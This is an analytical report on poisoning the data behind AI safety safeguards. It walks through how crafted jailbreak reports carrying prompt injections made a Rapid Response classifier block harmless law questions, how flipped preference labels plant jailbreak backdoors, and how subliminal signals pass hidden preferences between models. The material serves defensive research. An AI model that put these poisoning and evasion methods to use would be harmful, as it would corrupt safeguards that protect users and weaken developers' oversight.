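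Other choices help the attacker. Oversampling rare reactions, as Han and colleagues did with hearts, gives false ones more influence. So does a weighting that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, which counts each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down when there are ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up.

Ratings may also affect a model only indirectly, as they did at Meta, where Nie and colleagues described how to use user signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open research question. For tasks such as mathematics, a developer can ignore ratings and reward answers that pass an automatic check. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that false preferences cannot enter this kind of training, and gives the training method GRPO as an example. The protection comes from the automatic check, not GRPO itself, which Nie and colleagues used with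 reward models trained on preferences. Few automatic checks can settle whether a refusal was justified or advice was sensible, so developers will probably keep relying on human judgement for those questions.

The largest uncertainty may be how many honest users rate answers on the same subject as the attacker. Hillel and colleagues took their clean data from a general dataset, which was unlikely to contain anything about an animal they had invented. On a popular subject, thousands of honest ratings might contradict the attacker's.

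## Can reported jailbreaks corrupt the filter that learns from them?

In a laboratory experiment described in *Rapid Poison*, eighteen crafted jailbreak reports made a safety classifier block 98% of harmless questions about professional law. The attack exploits Rapid Response, a method that turns a few reported jailbreaks into thousands of training examples. Anthropic uses a version of this method.

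### How Rapid Response works

No developer has built a filter that withstands every jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed accepting that some will succeed and blocking each new kind soon after it appears:

1. The developer catches a jailbreak that worked, for example by reviewing the model's answers afterwards.
2. A language model writes variants of it. The model summarises the jailbreak's strategy and then applies that strategy to other harmful goals.
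3. The developer retrains its safety classifier on the variants, which it labels unsafe, and on a similar number of harmless requests.
4. The developer resets the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses requests about as often as it did before.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies, with 1,000 variants of each. Retraining the classifier after one example of each strategy cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of modified attacks by 93.6%. In one modified attack, for instance, a classifier trained on requests in one kind of code was tested on requests in Morse code. When the researchers instead trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% with all the variants.

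Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. However, the harmless requests used for training and testing all came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, so refusals might rise more for other kinds of harmless request.

The variants can also go wrong without any attacker. In one of the paper's examples, the language model was supposed to write a jailbreak about bombs but instead wrote a request for help building an alarm to warn a community of an emergency. A classifier trained to label such a request "unsafe" learns a small error. *Rapid Poison* describes a way to produce these errors on purpose.

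### How Anthropic uses the method

One way Anthropic responds to a new jailbreak is to train a classifier on machine-written variants of it, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which cites Peng and colleagues. The company aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test using about 16,000 prompts that people had written while attacking earlier classifiers. The company split the prompts by date and trained a classifier on variants of the older half. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, although deployment could take days longer. On a set of difficult biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more harmless biology examples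 would probably reduce them.

According to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, participants in the company's jailbreak bounty programme need approval, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and use accounts on which the company can "monitor and train on their jailbreak efforts". More than 100 people take part each month. An attacker would have to join the programme or get a jailbreak noticed some other way, such as by posting it where Anthropic's contractors look.

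The two 2025 documents don't explain how Anthropic screens reports before a model writes variants of them. *Rapid Poison* therefore tested the published method, not Anthropic's system, although its first author lists Anthropic as one of his affiliations.

### How 18 reports became 1% of the training data

The attacker in *Rapid Poison* can only submit jailbreaks, and can't change the harmless examples or any labels. Each report has to contain a working jailbreak, or the developer would discard it. The attacker adds a prompt injection, which is text that a language model wrongly treats as instructions. The injection makes the model that writes variants of reported jailbreaks produce harmless questions on a subject the attacker chooses. The developer's system labels all variants unsafe, including these questions, so the classifier learns to block that subject.

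Checking that each report is a real jailbreak doesn't help. A judging model rated 97% of the crafted reports as harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary ones. As in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the attacker doesn't misrepresent the submission. The false labels arise later, when the system treats every variant of a jailbreak as a jailbreak.

The experiment used 900 reports, 300 for each of three types of jailbreak. The system produced 1,000 variants per type, so each report led to

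1,000 / 300 ≈ 3.33 variants.

The 3,000 variants and 3,000 harmless requests made up a training set of 6,000 samples. To supply 1% of it, or 60 samples, an attacker needs 60 / 3.33 = 18 reports. The attacker's share depends on the total:

| Total | Supplied by the attacker | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 training samples | About 60 | 1% |
| 3,000 samples labelled unsafe | About 60 | 2% |
| 900 reported jailbreaks | 18 | 2% |
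| 300 reports of the type the attacker used | 18 | 6% |

The system used each report three or four times, so 18 reports could produce between 54 and 72 samples. Some injections failed, so the actual number was lower.

*Rapid Poison* also warns that a single crafted report can become "hundreds" of training examples. That doesn't match its experiments, but it could happen if the developer had few reports. If the developer generated 1,000 variants from ten reports of a new jailbreak, each report would produce 100 training examples. One crafted report would supply 1.7% of a training set of 6,000, more than all 18 crafted reports did in the experiment. If the developer had only one report, as in Peng and colleagues' main test, and that report were crafted, it would supply about 17%.

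By this arithmetic, the attack takes the least effort just after a new kind of jailbreak appears, when the developer is in the greatest hurry. But a person could easily read ten reports, and nobody has tested the attack under these conditions.

### What the filter wrongly blocked

The researchers poisoned Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier from Meta, and used Google's Gemini models to write the variants. They trained the classifier until it reached at least 90% accuracy on each type of jailbreak, so a developer who checked only whether it still caught jailbreaks would probably have been satisfied.

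The table shows how often the classifier blocked harmless exam questions when the attacker targeted their subject and poisoned 1% of the training samples.

| Targeted subject | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High-school biology | 47% |
| Average for the targeted subjects | 77.8% |
| Average for other subjects | 4.7% |

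Without poisoning, the classifier blocked almost none of these questions. The econometrics attack also affected other quantitative subjects, such as machine learning, while the law attack was more precise.

Attacks that targeted a format were even more effective. The classifier blocked every multiple-choice question after one attack and about 90% of plain-text questions after another. Similar results on a different question set suggest that it had learned to recognise the format rather than particular questions. An attack that targeted the name ChatGPT made it block 98% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT, but also 19% of those that mentioned Claude. Another attack made it block every task in a set of programming problems without affecting ordinary chat requests.

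The results for ordinary requests in general are less clear. The paper's introduction reports false-positive rates of up to 88% at a 1% poisoning rate, but a caption in its results gives 39–50% at 5%. Either would make a chatbot nearly unusable. The unpoisoned classifier blocked only 0.8–3.2% of the same requests.

Most of this damage depended on the prompt injection. When the researchers only added a product's name to the jailbreaks, the classifier blocked 6–9.5% of harmless requests that mentioned the product. This attack is much weaker but would be harder to screen out, because the reports contain no instructions to the model that writes the variants.

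The paper also reports attacks that caused false negatives. With 1% of the training samples poisoned, a backdoor let through up to 96% of harmful requests that contained the attacker's cue.

### How false positives could loosen the filter

*Rapid Poison* suggests that false positives could push a developer into raising the classifier's threshold, at the cost of missed jailbreaks, but doesn't measure this effect. Rapid Response could even loosen the filter automatically, because its last step resets the threshold to keep refusals at their old level. Suppose that a classifier blocks requests scoring above 0.5, which catches 950 of 1,000 jailbreaks and wrongly blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless requests. Poisoning then pushes another 400 harmless requests to scores between 0.5 and 0.8. To get back to 20 false positives, the system raises the threshold to 0.8. If 150 of the jailbreaks it used to catch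 score between 0.5 and 0.8, it now misses 200 instead of 50. (These numbers are invented, and the effect is an inference from the method.)

The threshold would change only if the requests used to set it included enough of the kind the attacker had targeted. An attack on professional law would hardly change the refusal rate across general chat, so the threshold would stay the same and lawyers would complain about refusals. The developer might then exempt legal questions from the filter, which would give the attacker a predictable way to get harmful requests through by presenting them as legal questions.

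Developers sometimes accept false positives to fix a jailbreak quickly. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that the filter it trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Nothing suggests that the report was dishonest, and the company didn't say whether it had used machine-written variants. But a developer that expects an urgent fix to block some harmless requests may not suspect poisoning when that happens.

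Deliberate caution could also hide an attack. Anthropic says Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers aren't meant to block debugging, and that when they do, it is probably a side effect of its "safety margin". This margin makes the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. A developer would learn more from comparing the old and new classifiers on harmless questions, subject by subject, than from users' complaints.

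### The defences tested

The researchers tried using a small Gemini model to screen each report for signs of an injection before any variants were written. It missed 10.3% of the crafted reports and rejected 3.8% of the clean ones.

At those rates, about two of the 18 crafted reports would get through and supply roughly 0.1% of the training samples, while the developer would lose about 11 of every 300 honest reports. The paper doesn't show how much damage the remaining poison would do. The screening model also missed some attacks more often than others, including 24.1% of the reports aimed at programming tasks. An attacker who knew this could expect to get 18 such reports through by submitting about 75.

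Repeated attempts would be risky for an attacker if the developer investigated people whose reports were rejected. If the screening model's mistakes were independent, someone who sent three crafted reports would have only about a 0.1% chance of getting all three past it at the average miss rate. But an honest contributor who sent three reports would have an 11% chance of at least one rejection, so automatic bans would exclude some of the contributors the developer needs. An attacker could also use a new account for each report.

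Having the screening model remove the injection and keep the jailbreak worked badly. It deleted everything in 35% of the crafted reports it caught, and left traces of the injection in 56%. Discarding the whole report is safer for the classifier, but every crafted report contains a working jailbreak that the developer would still need to fix, perhaps by having a staff member write a clean example.

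The other defence worked better. The researchers replaced Gemini with Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections, and repeated the attack on professional law. The share of harmless law questions blocked fell from 98% to 0%. They tested this defence on only one subject. They also reported only false positives, so it isn't clear how well the resulting classifier caught jailbreaks.

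*Rapid Poison* suggests that a specialised model would probably write worse variants than a leading general one. Peng and colleagues' results give some reason to think that this drop in quality would be tolerable. They used an ordinary Llama model of the same size, 70 billion parameters, to write variants in their main experiments. Switching from the weakest model they tried for this task to the strongest reduced successful attacks by about 40%, while going from no variants to 1,000 per strategy reduced them by almost 90%.

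A developer could also check each variant after the model has written it. This looks promising against the false-positive attacks, because the planted samples are plainly harmless questions, and it would also catch unintended failures such as the community alarm. *Rapid Poison* discusses such a filter without testing it, and warns that it might remove useful variety. The judging model failed to recognise 10% of ordinary jailbreak reports as harmful, so a similar check might discard a similar share of good variants. Those would tend to be the best-disguised ones, which are the most useful for training the classifier.

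### Does a fast filter have to be easy to poison?

*Rapid Poison* argues that systems like Rapid Response can't combine fast adaptation, resistance to poisoning and good generalisation from the classifier's training examples to new inputs.

Rapid Response is useful because a classifier can learn to recognise a whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples. The same ability lets an attacker make it treat legal questions in general as unsafe by planting about 60 questions. A classifier that needed thousands of examples to learn would be harder to poison, but much slower to block a new jailbreak.

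The evidence for a conflict with speed is weaker. Reading 900 reports with a small model, or using a different model to write the variants, should add little time when evaluation takes one to two hours and deployment can take days. Anthropic's process has been slower still. The company acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that privately found jailbreaks took longer to fix than it had hoped. It also generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant change to its classifiers. The bounty is a good test for false negatives, but people who earn money by getting past a filter have little reason to report that it blocks harmless legal questions.

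The SecAlign result also counts against the claim that the three goals are incompatible, since changing the model stopped the law attack with no obvious loss of speed. The researchers reply that they used fixed injections without adapting them to the defences, and that stronger attacks have beaten SecAlign in other studies. They expect automated methods to find injections that work against any model used to write variants. If so, their results understate what a determined attacker could do.

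Other features of the experiment may make the danger look greater than it is. The attacker supplied 6% of all reports of one type, no person read the reports, and the experiment used an open classifier instead of a commercial one. Commercial classifiers may learn differently, and their training data may include many more harmless examples. The paper reports no attack on a working product.

The three-way conflict is therefore better understood as a problem with a particular design than as a general rule. Rapid Response is easy to poison when the model that writes the variants follows hidden instructions and nobody checks its output. Nobody has yet tested whether a careful developer can fix both problems without losing much protection against new jailbreaks when the attacker adapts.

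## How much damage can a poisoned safety dataset do?

Someone who writes entries in a safety dataset has more control than a user who can only rate answers. A paid annotator may choose both the prompt and the label. A company that sells data or a volunteer who uploads it may also write the answers. The same false entries can affect every model trained on that dataset. The evidence on the damage comes from laboratory experiments, and none of these studies reports a saboteur in a real safety dataset.

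### How one dataset reaches many models

HH-RLHF is a preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Each entry contains a conversation with an AI assistant and two possible final answers, and records which answer a person judged more helpful or less harmful. The harmlessness portion has roughly 42,500 training comparisons. For each one, a single annotator chose the prompt and ranked the answers.

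Other researchers soon used HH-RLHF too. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used it to train versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, used it on 22 models from developers including Meta, Google and Alibaba. In June 2026, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used it on newer Llama and Qwen models. Four months later, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* started from public copies of two models already trained on HH-RLHF, because repeating that training would have taken too much computing power.

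Anyone who downloads such a model relies on its training data, perhaps without having seen it. If Anthropic corrected a false entry in HH-RLHF today, models already trained on it would not change. The four papers document reuse in research only, so they don't show whether HH-RLHF has influenced any commercial product.

### A backdoor made from false labels

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who added a secret cue to the prompt in some of the harmlessness comparisons and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer counted as better. They wanted a backdoor that would make the finished chatbot obey any harmful request containing the cue.

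Poisoning the reward model took little data. Before the attack, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the harmless answer higher in 73% of test comparisons. After training with 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5% of the preference data), it did so in only 42.5% of comparisons that contained the cue, but in 74.5% of those without it, about the same as before.

The chatbot itself was much harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr tested LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and in both, the backdoor emerged only when the attacker had supplied 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100. They thought this was probably impractical for a real attacker. A rate of 3% was enough if the final stage of training ran twice as long, or if the attacker targeted only one harmful topic.

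### Why a reward model can dilute poison

The attacker's labels train only the reward model. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers the chatbot writes itself, so the attacker doesn't choose them. The chatbot can learn the backdoor only if it receives prompts containing the cue, sometimes answers them harmfully, and gets a higher score when it does.

Suppose 0.5% of the prompts contain the cue and the chatbot answers one in ten of those harmfully. Then five out of 10,000 practice answers earn rewards that reinforce the backdoor. If 5% of the prompts contain the cue, that number rises to 50. This stage usually also deducts points when the chatbot drifts far from its original behaviour, and a handful of rewards may not outweigh that penalty.

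Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer uses the same prompts for both stages, as Anthropic did in the work behind HH-RLHF. They didn't test separate, trusted prompts for reinforcement learning, which would probably stop this attack because the chatbot would never be trained on prompts containing the cue.

DPO, the form of preference training that learns directly from pairs of answers, has no such intermediate step. It uses the reward model's formula, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), but replaces the difference in scores with

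d = β × [ln(p(a) / p₀(a)) − ln(p(b) / p₀(b))].

Here a is the answer labelled better, b is the other answer, p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before training, and β is a constant. Training increases d, which makes answer a more likely relative to b. If an attacker has labelled a harmful answer as better, the model learns directly from that answer.

*Sequential Data Poisoning* compared the two methods on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. With DPO, an attacker who reversed 2% of the preference pairs got a small Qwen model to comply with every harmful test request that contained the cue. Reversing 1.5% achieved 93%. With a reward model, reversing 5% had almost no effect by itself. (The paper attributes both results to the same small model but contradicts this elsewhere, so the comparison may involve two models.)

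DPO doesn't guarantee the attacker success, since a model can learn a false preference without acting on it, as in the BenchDoor experiments.

A reward model also offers less protection if the attacker has poisoned an earlier stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, including refusals. *Sequential Data Poisoning* found that corrupting 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, about 90 entries, created a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced its success rate to nearly zero, so a developer might think it was gone. But when the attacker had also reversed 5% of the reward model's comparisons, which achieved little on its own, the backdoor survived in the larger models.

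With DPO, the paper reports that splitting 1.5% poisoning between the two stages worked better than putting it all into preference pairs. The split attack also used fewer poisoned examples in total, because the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If the experiment used all 42,500 or so comparisons, the split attack needed about 23 refusal examples and 425 preference pairs for 100% success, while the other attack used about 640 pairs for 93%.

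### Longer answers and planted brand names

A poisoned safety dataset can also change behaviour that has little to do with safety. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot give longer answers, which cost customers more when a provider charges by length. They reversed 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, and used it to train a reward model for LLaMA-7B. They chose pairs in which the shorter answer had been preferred and reversing the label would harm safety least.

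The poisoned chatbot gave longer answers than a clean one on 73% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%. The attack's main limitation is that the attacker had to examine the whole dataset to choose the pairs. A publisher or supplier could do that, but a single annotator probably couldn't.

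As a simple defence, Wang and colleagues discarded the 5% of training examples that the reward model fit worst. The chatbot still gave longer answers to 65% of prompts, and the share of its answers that were harmful rose to 12%. The filter had apparently removed honest examples that helped keep the chatbot safe.

To test a form of hidden advertising, Fu and colleagues used DPO to train 22 models on a version of HH-RLHF in which 3% of the entries contained a cue and a preferred answer rewritten to mention a chosen brand, politician or political subject. The cue raised the rate of mentions, averaged over four targets, by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Whether larger models were more or less vulnerable depended on the model family.

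A model that resists one cue may not resist another. With the standard cue, Llama-3-8B mentioned the carmaker Tesla only 5.6 percentage points more often than a clean model, but with a different cue, the increase was 97 points. The ranking of models in *PoisonBench* may therefore depend as much on the cue as on the models.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues altered 5% of UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. When the cue was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12. An attacker who can damage one quality may therefore have much less success with another, even in the same dataset.

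### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

As with false ratings, a large dataset protects against poisoning only if an attack needs a fixed share of the data. If a fixed number of examples is enough, a larger dataset may give attackers more places to insert them.

The strongest evidence that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the dataset, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch on general text, a stage called pretraining. In all of them, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a cue, while 100 were too few. The same 250 worked even though the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For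 the 13-billion-parameter model, they made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how a safety dataset is used. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a cue was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The formula they fitted to the results is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

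where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. As b grows, 0.86^b shrinks towards zero, so the size of the dataset soon hardly matters. For a success rate of 80%, the formula requires about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000, and about 34 if the dataset grows tenfold to 100,000. If the share mattered instead, the attacker would need 320. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit their data about as well, but the raw results also show little effect of dataset size.

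Other studies report percentages, and most can't settle the question. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, summarises an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data had lasting effects for three of four attack aims, all except jailbreaking. According to Souly and colleagues, that experiment gave models of every size the same amount of data. When the dataset size is fixed, the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rise together.

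| Study | Training stage | Behaviour | Poison needed or used | Did the total data vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a cue | 250 documents | Yes, over 20-fold |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning on example answers | Harmful answers after a cue | About 30 examples, by the fitted formula | Yes, 100-fold |
| Experiment summarised in the *TrojAI Final Report* | Pretraining | Several, including false beliefs | 0.1% of the data | No |
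| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Harmful answers after a cue | 5% of comparisons | No |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO | Brand or political mentions after a cue | 3% of preference pairs | No |

Rando and Tramèr argued that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. When they ran reinforcement learning twice on 3% poisoned data, the chatbot trained on poisoned prompts about 2,550 times in total. The backdoor was still weaker than after one run on 5% poisoned data, where the chatbot trained on poisoned prompts about 2,100 times. But repeating the same prompts isn't the same as adding new ones, so this is weak evidence.

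Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose in a roughly straight line. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, their fitted line is

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate as a share of all preference pairs. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2. Fu and colleagues concluded that even minimal poisoning can greatly change a model, but the formula points the other way for very small amounts: at a rate of 0.1%, mentions rise by only 15%, from about 0.06% of answers to 0.07%. The line also fits some results badly. For Qwen-1.5-14B it predicts mentions of Tesla in about 6.5% of answers at a 3% poisoning rate, while the main experiment found an increase of 65 percentage points.

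*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the share of poisoned examples can matter. The researchers used fine-tuning to give models a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, a share of 40% in both cases.

The two findings may be compatible. Honest data never contains the secret cue, so adding more of it doesn't contradict the response that the cue triggers. A general preference has no cue, so every neutral example on a similar subject may weaken it. This explanation is an inference, and it doesn't account for the false financial news in *LLM Hypnosis*, which had no cue either but was weakened only modestly by extra clean data. For now, a developer would be unwise to assume that a large dataset protects against backdoors.

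A backdoor that works with 250 documents also may not survive into the finished product. Souly and colleagues didn't test their pretraining attacks against realistic safety training. In a simplified test on GPT-3.5, about 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of a language-switching backdoor to below 30%. The number of poisoned examples needed to plant that backdoor also depended on the training settings. Reaching 80% success took 20 examples when training made the largest adjustments per example, and 90 when the adjustments were one-sixteenth the size.

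### Can filters find the poison?

Safety datasets are hard to screen because they contain dangerous prompts on purpose. A filter that removed everything about weapons would also remove the examples that teach a model to refuse. Looking for unusual entries may not work either. The TrojAI report describes an attack on DPO that poisoned 0.5% of the data and got past simple anomaly detection, and *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that reversed only 0.3% of preference labels and evaded conventional defences.

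Some harmful data may not look suspicious to a reader. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers also came to favour owls. The researchers call this subliminal learning. The same method could pass on broadly harmful behaviour.

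*Subliminal Learning*, the team's summary, reports that the effect occurs only when the teacher and the student share the same base model. An attacker would therefore need to know which model the developer was going to train. That is easy to find out for a popular open model, but much harder for one that a company has kept private. Nature Asia adds that most of the traits tested were simple and that nobody yet understands how the data carries them.

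The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. If that is right, developers who retrain the entire model may face less risk from it. The effect also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether those models were trained with LoRA.

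*Phantom Transfer* showed that a preference can pass between models without a shared base when the training data is ordinary text instead of numbers. Draganov and colleagues instructed Google's Gemma 3 to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan, while writing short answers to everyday prompts. They deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target. Models from other families still acquired the preference from the remaining answers, though its strength varied widely. For example, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers about its favourites, and Gemma-4-12B in 6%.

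Draganov and colleagues tested 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none worked consistently. In one, they told GPT-5.1-mini how the attack worked and what its target was, then asked it to remove suspicious entries. It flagged at most 6% of any poisoned dataset, although it had caught every poisoned entry in several older attacks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the cleaned data. Models trained on unpoisoned data almost never named it.

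| Target | A random tenth removed, for comparison | Filtered by a model that knew about the attack | Every answer reworded by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Rewording helped most, but it would be a risky way to clean jailbreak data because an example's usefulness may depend on its exact wording.

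These results are less alarming for a dataset with many contributors. In the main experiments, the attacker wrote every answer, which a supplier could do but a lone annotator couldn't. The attack changed what models said they liked. The researchers didn't test whether it could weaken refusals, or whether human reviewers could spot a pattern across many entries.

A developer can estimate how much each example contributed to an unwanted behaviour instead of reading the data. The usual method compares how an example adjusts the model with the adjustment that would make the behaviour more likely. If the two adjustments point the same way, the example is suspect. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* on three small open models that had learned from number sequences to prefer certain animals.

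When a Qwen model had learned to prefer dogs, removing the most suspect examples reduced the preference to below its original level. This had less effect on a preference for elephants, and on an OLMo model it had almost no effect for any animal except dogs. Ignoring individual numbers or symbols during training generally worked better than removing whole examples, perhaps because only a few of the numbers or symbols carried the signal.

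The method also requires the developer to know which behaviour to look for, and an attacker is unlikely to reveal it. Traits may pass through other data as well as the text of the answers. Weckbecker and colleagues cite work in which a trait passed through binary preference labels alone.

### Sabotage and ordinary mistakes

Public safety datasets contain doubtful labels even when everyone involved is honest. In one HH-RLHF entry, a user asks why some people refuse the COVID-19 vaccine. The annotator preferred an answer that mentioned fears of side effects over one that said the vaccines had been tested and proven safe. *Sequential Data Poisoning* illustrates its attack by reversing this label, though the "poisoned" label is arguably better than the original.

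*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes such noise to difficult questions, a shortage of experts and consistent differences between annotators. Even Rando and Tramèr's clean reward models disagreed with the annotators in about a quarter of test comparisons. Some of those disagreements were the models' mistakes, so the figure is not the dataset's error rate.

Ordinary labeling mistakes do less damage than their number suggests if they are spread evenly. If a quarter of the 42,500 harmlessness labels were wrong, about 10,600 would be false, but correct labels would still outnumber them three to one for any kind of prompt, so the reward model would learn to rank responses correctly. Rando and Tramèr's attacker needed only 212 false labels to mislead the reward model, because no prompts with the cue had correct labels.

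Methods built for random mistakes may therefore do little against sabotage. rDPO, a variant of DPO, is meant to tolerate wrong labels, but when Fu and colleagues used it on Llama-2-7B, the average damage from their attack fell only from 30 points to 28.6. Another variant, IPO, reduced the damage to 22.7, possibly because it is less prone to overfitting individual examples.

A targeted attack can produce a chatbot that looks safer than one produced by a cruder attack. Wang and colleagues also reversed 5% of the labels, chosen at random from pairs in which the longer answer had lost. The resulting chatbot gave harmful answers 13.7% of the time, compared with 9.9% after the targeted attack. A developer who checked only for harmful answers would have worried more about the chatbot from the cruder attack.

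Anthropic let the same person choose the prompt and rank the answers, which made it easier for a rogue annotator to poison the data. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving the two jobs to different people. This would take more labour, but the second person would probably notice some honest mistakes as well as some deliberate ones. Splitting the jobs would not help against a malicious supplier who employs both people.

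## What do AI organisations share, and could false entries mislead those who oversee AI?

Six competing AI developers already send one another examples of attacks on their models. A false entry could affect several companies' safeguards at once and distort the tests of them, though the companies have reported no such case. The closest evidence comes from simulated attacks on a public ranking of AI models, from a software project that received a stream of worthless vulnerability reports, and from the antivirus industry.

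### What the companies exchange

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the voluntary agreement that members signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to access a model without authorisation, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

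By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared whole repositories of jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop test datasets of "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine ways members may use the information they receive, including generating training data to fix known safety gaps, improving safeguards and building benchmarks. The same false entry could therefore reach both a filter and the test meant to check that filter.

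The brief also separates three activities that people often confuse:

- Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and participants both give and receive.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and repairing the damage.

A false entry in a shared repository might train a filter, while a false incident report would mostly waste officials' time or mislead them about the risks. During an incident response, false data could lead people who are short of time to pursue the wrong cause. These are inferences, as the brief doesn't discuss false entries. The Forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for a workshop in May 2026.

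Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and the companies regard it as adversarial when it breaks their terms of service. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the companies have not published what kind of data they exchange. If it includes suspicious accounts or network addresses, a false entry could get a legitimate customer blocked by all three. The companies also have a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying their models.

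### Government channels

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accepts reports about attacks on AI systems. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) is mainly for partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group of companies and agencies, but anyone else can send information by email. CISA uses a checklist to ask senders whether they obtained the information directly or through another organisation, and how confident they are in it, but it accepts reports without these answers.

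CISA then validates and analyses what it receives, although the playbook doesn't explain how. It anonymises reports before passing them on, which protects companies that would otherwise not report attacks but could make false agreement harder to spot. Unless CISA says so, a recipient of two anonymous warnings about the same attack can't tell whether two companies found it independently or one copied the other.

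The playbook covers cybersecurity only. It tells people to take AI safety problems, such as risks to life or health, elsewhere.

The AI industry has been slower to get a dedicated centre. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Similar centres already pass warnings between companies and government in sectors like finance and healthcare. In February 2026 a CISA official said a draft memo was going through approval and there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* added that the government wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already do. The government doesn't seem to have announced a launch since.

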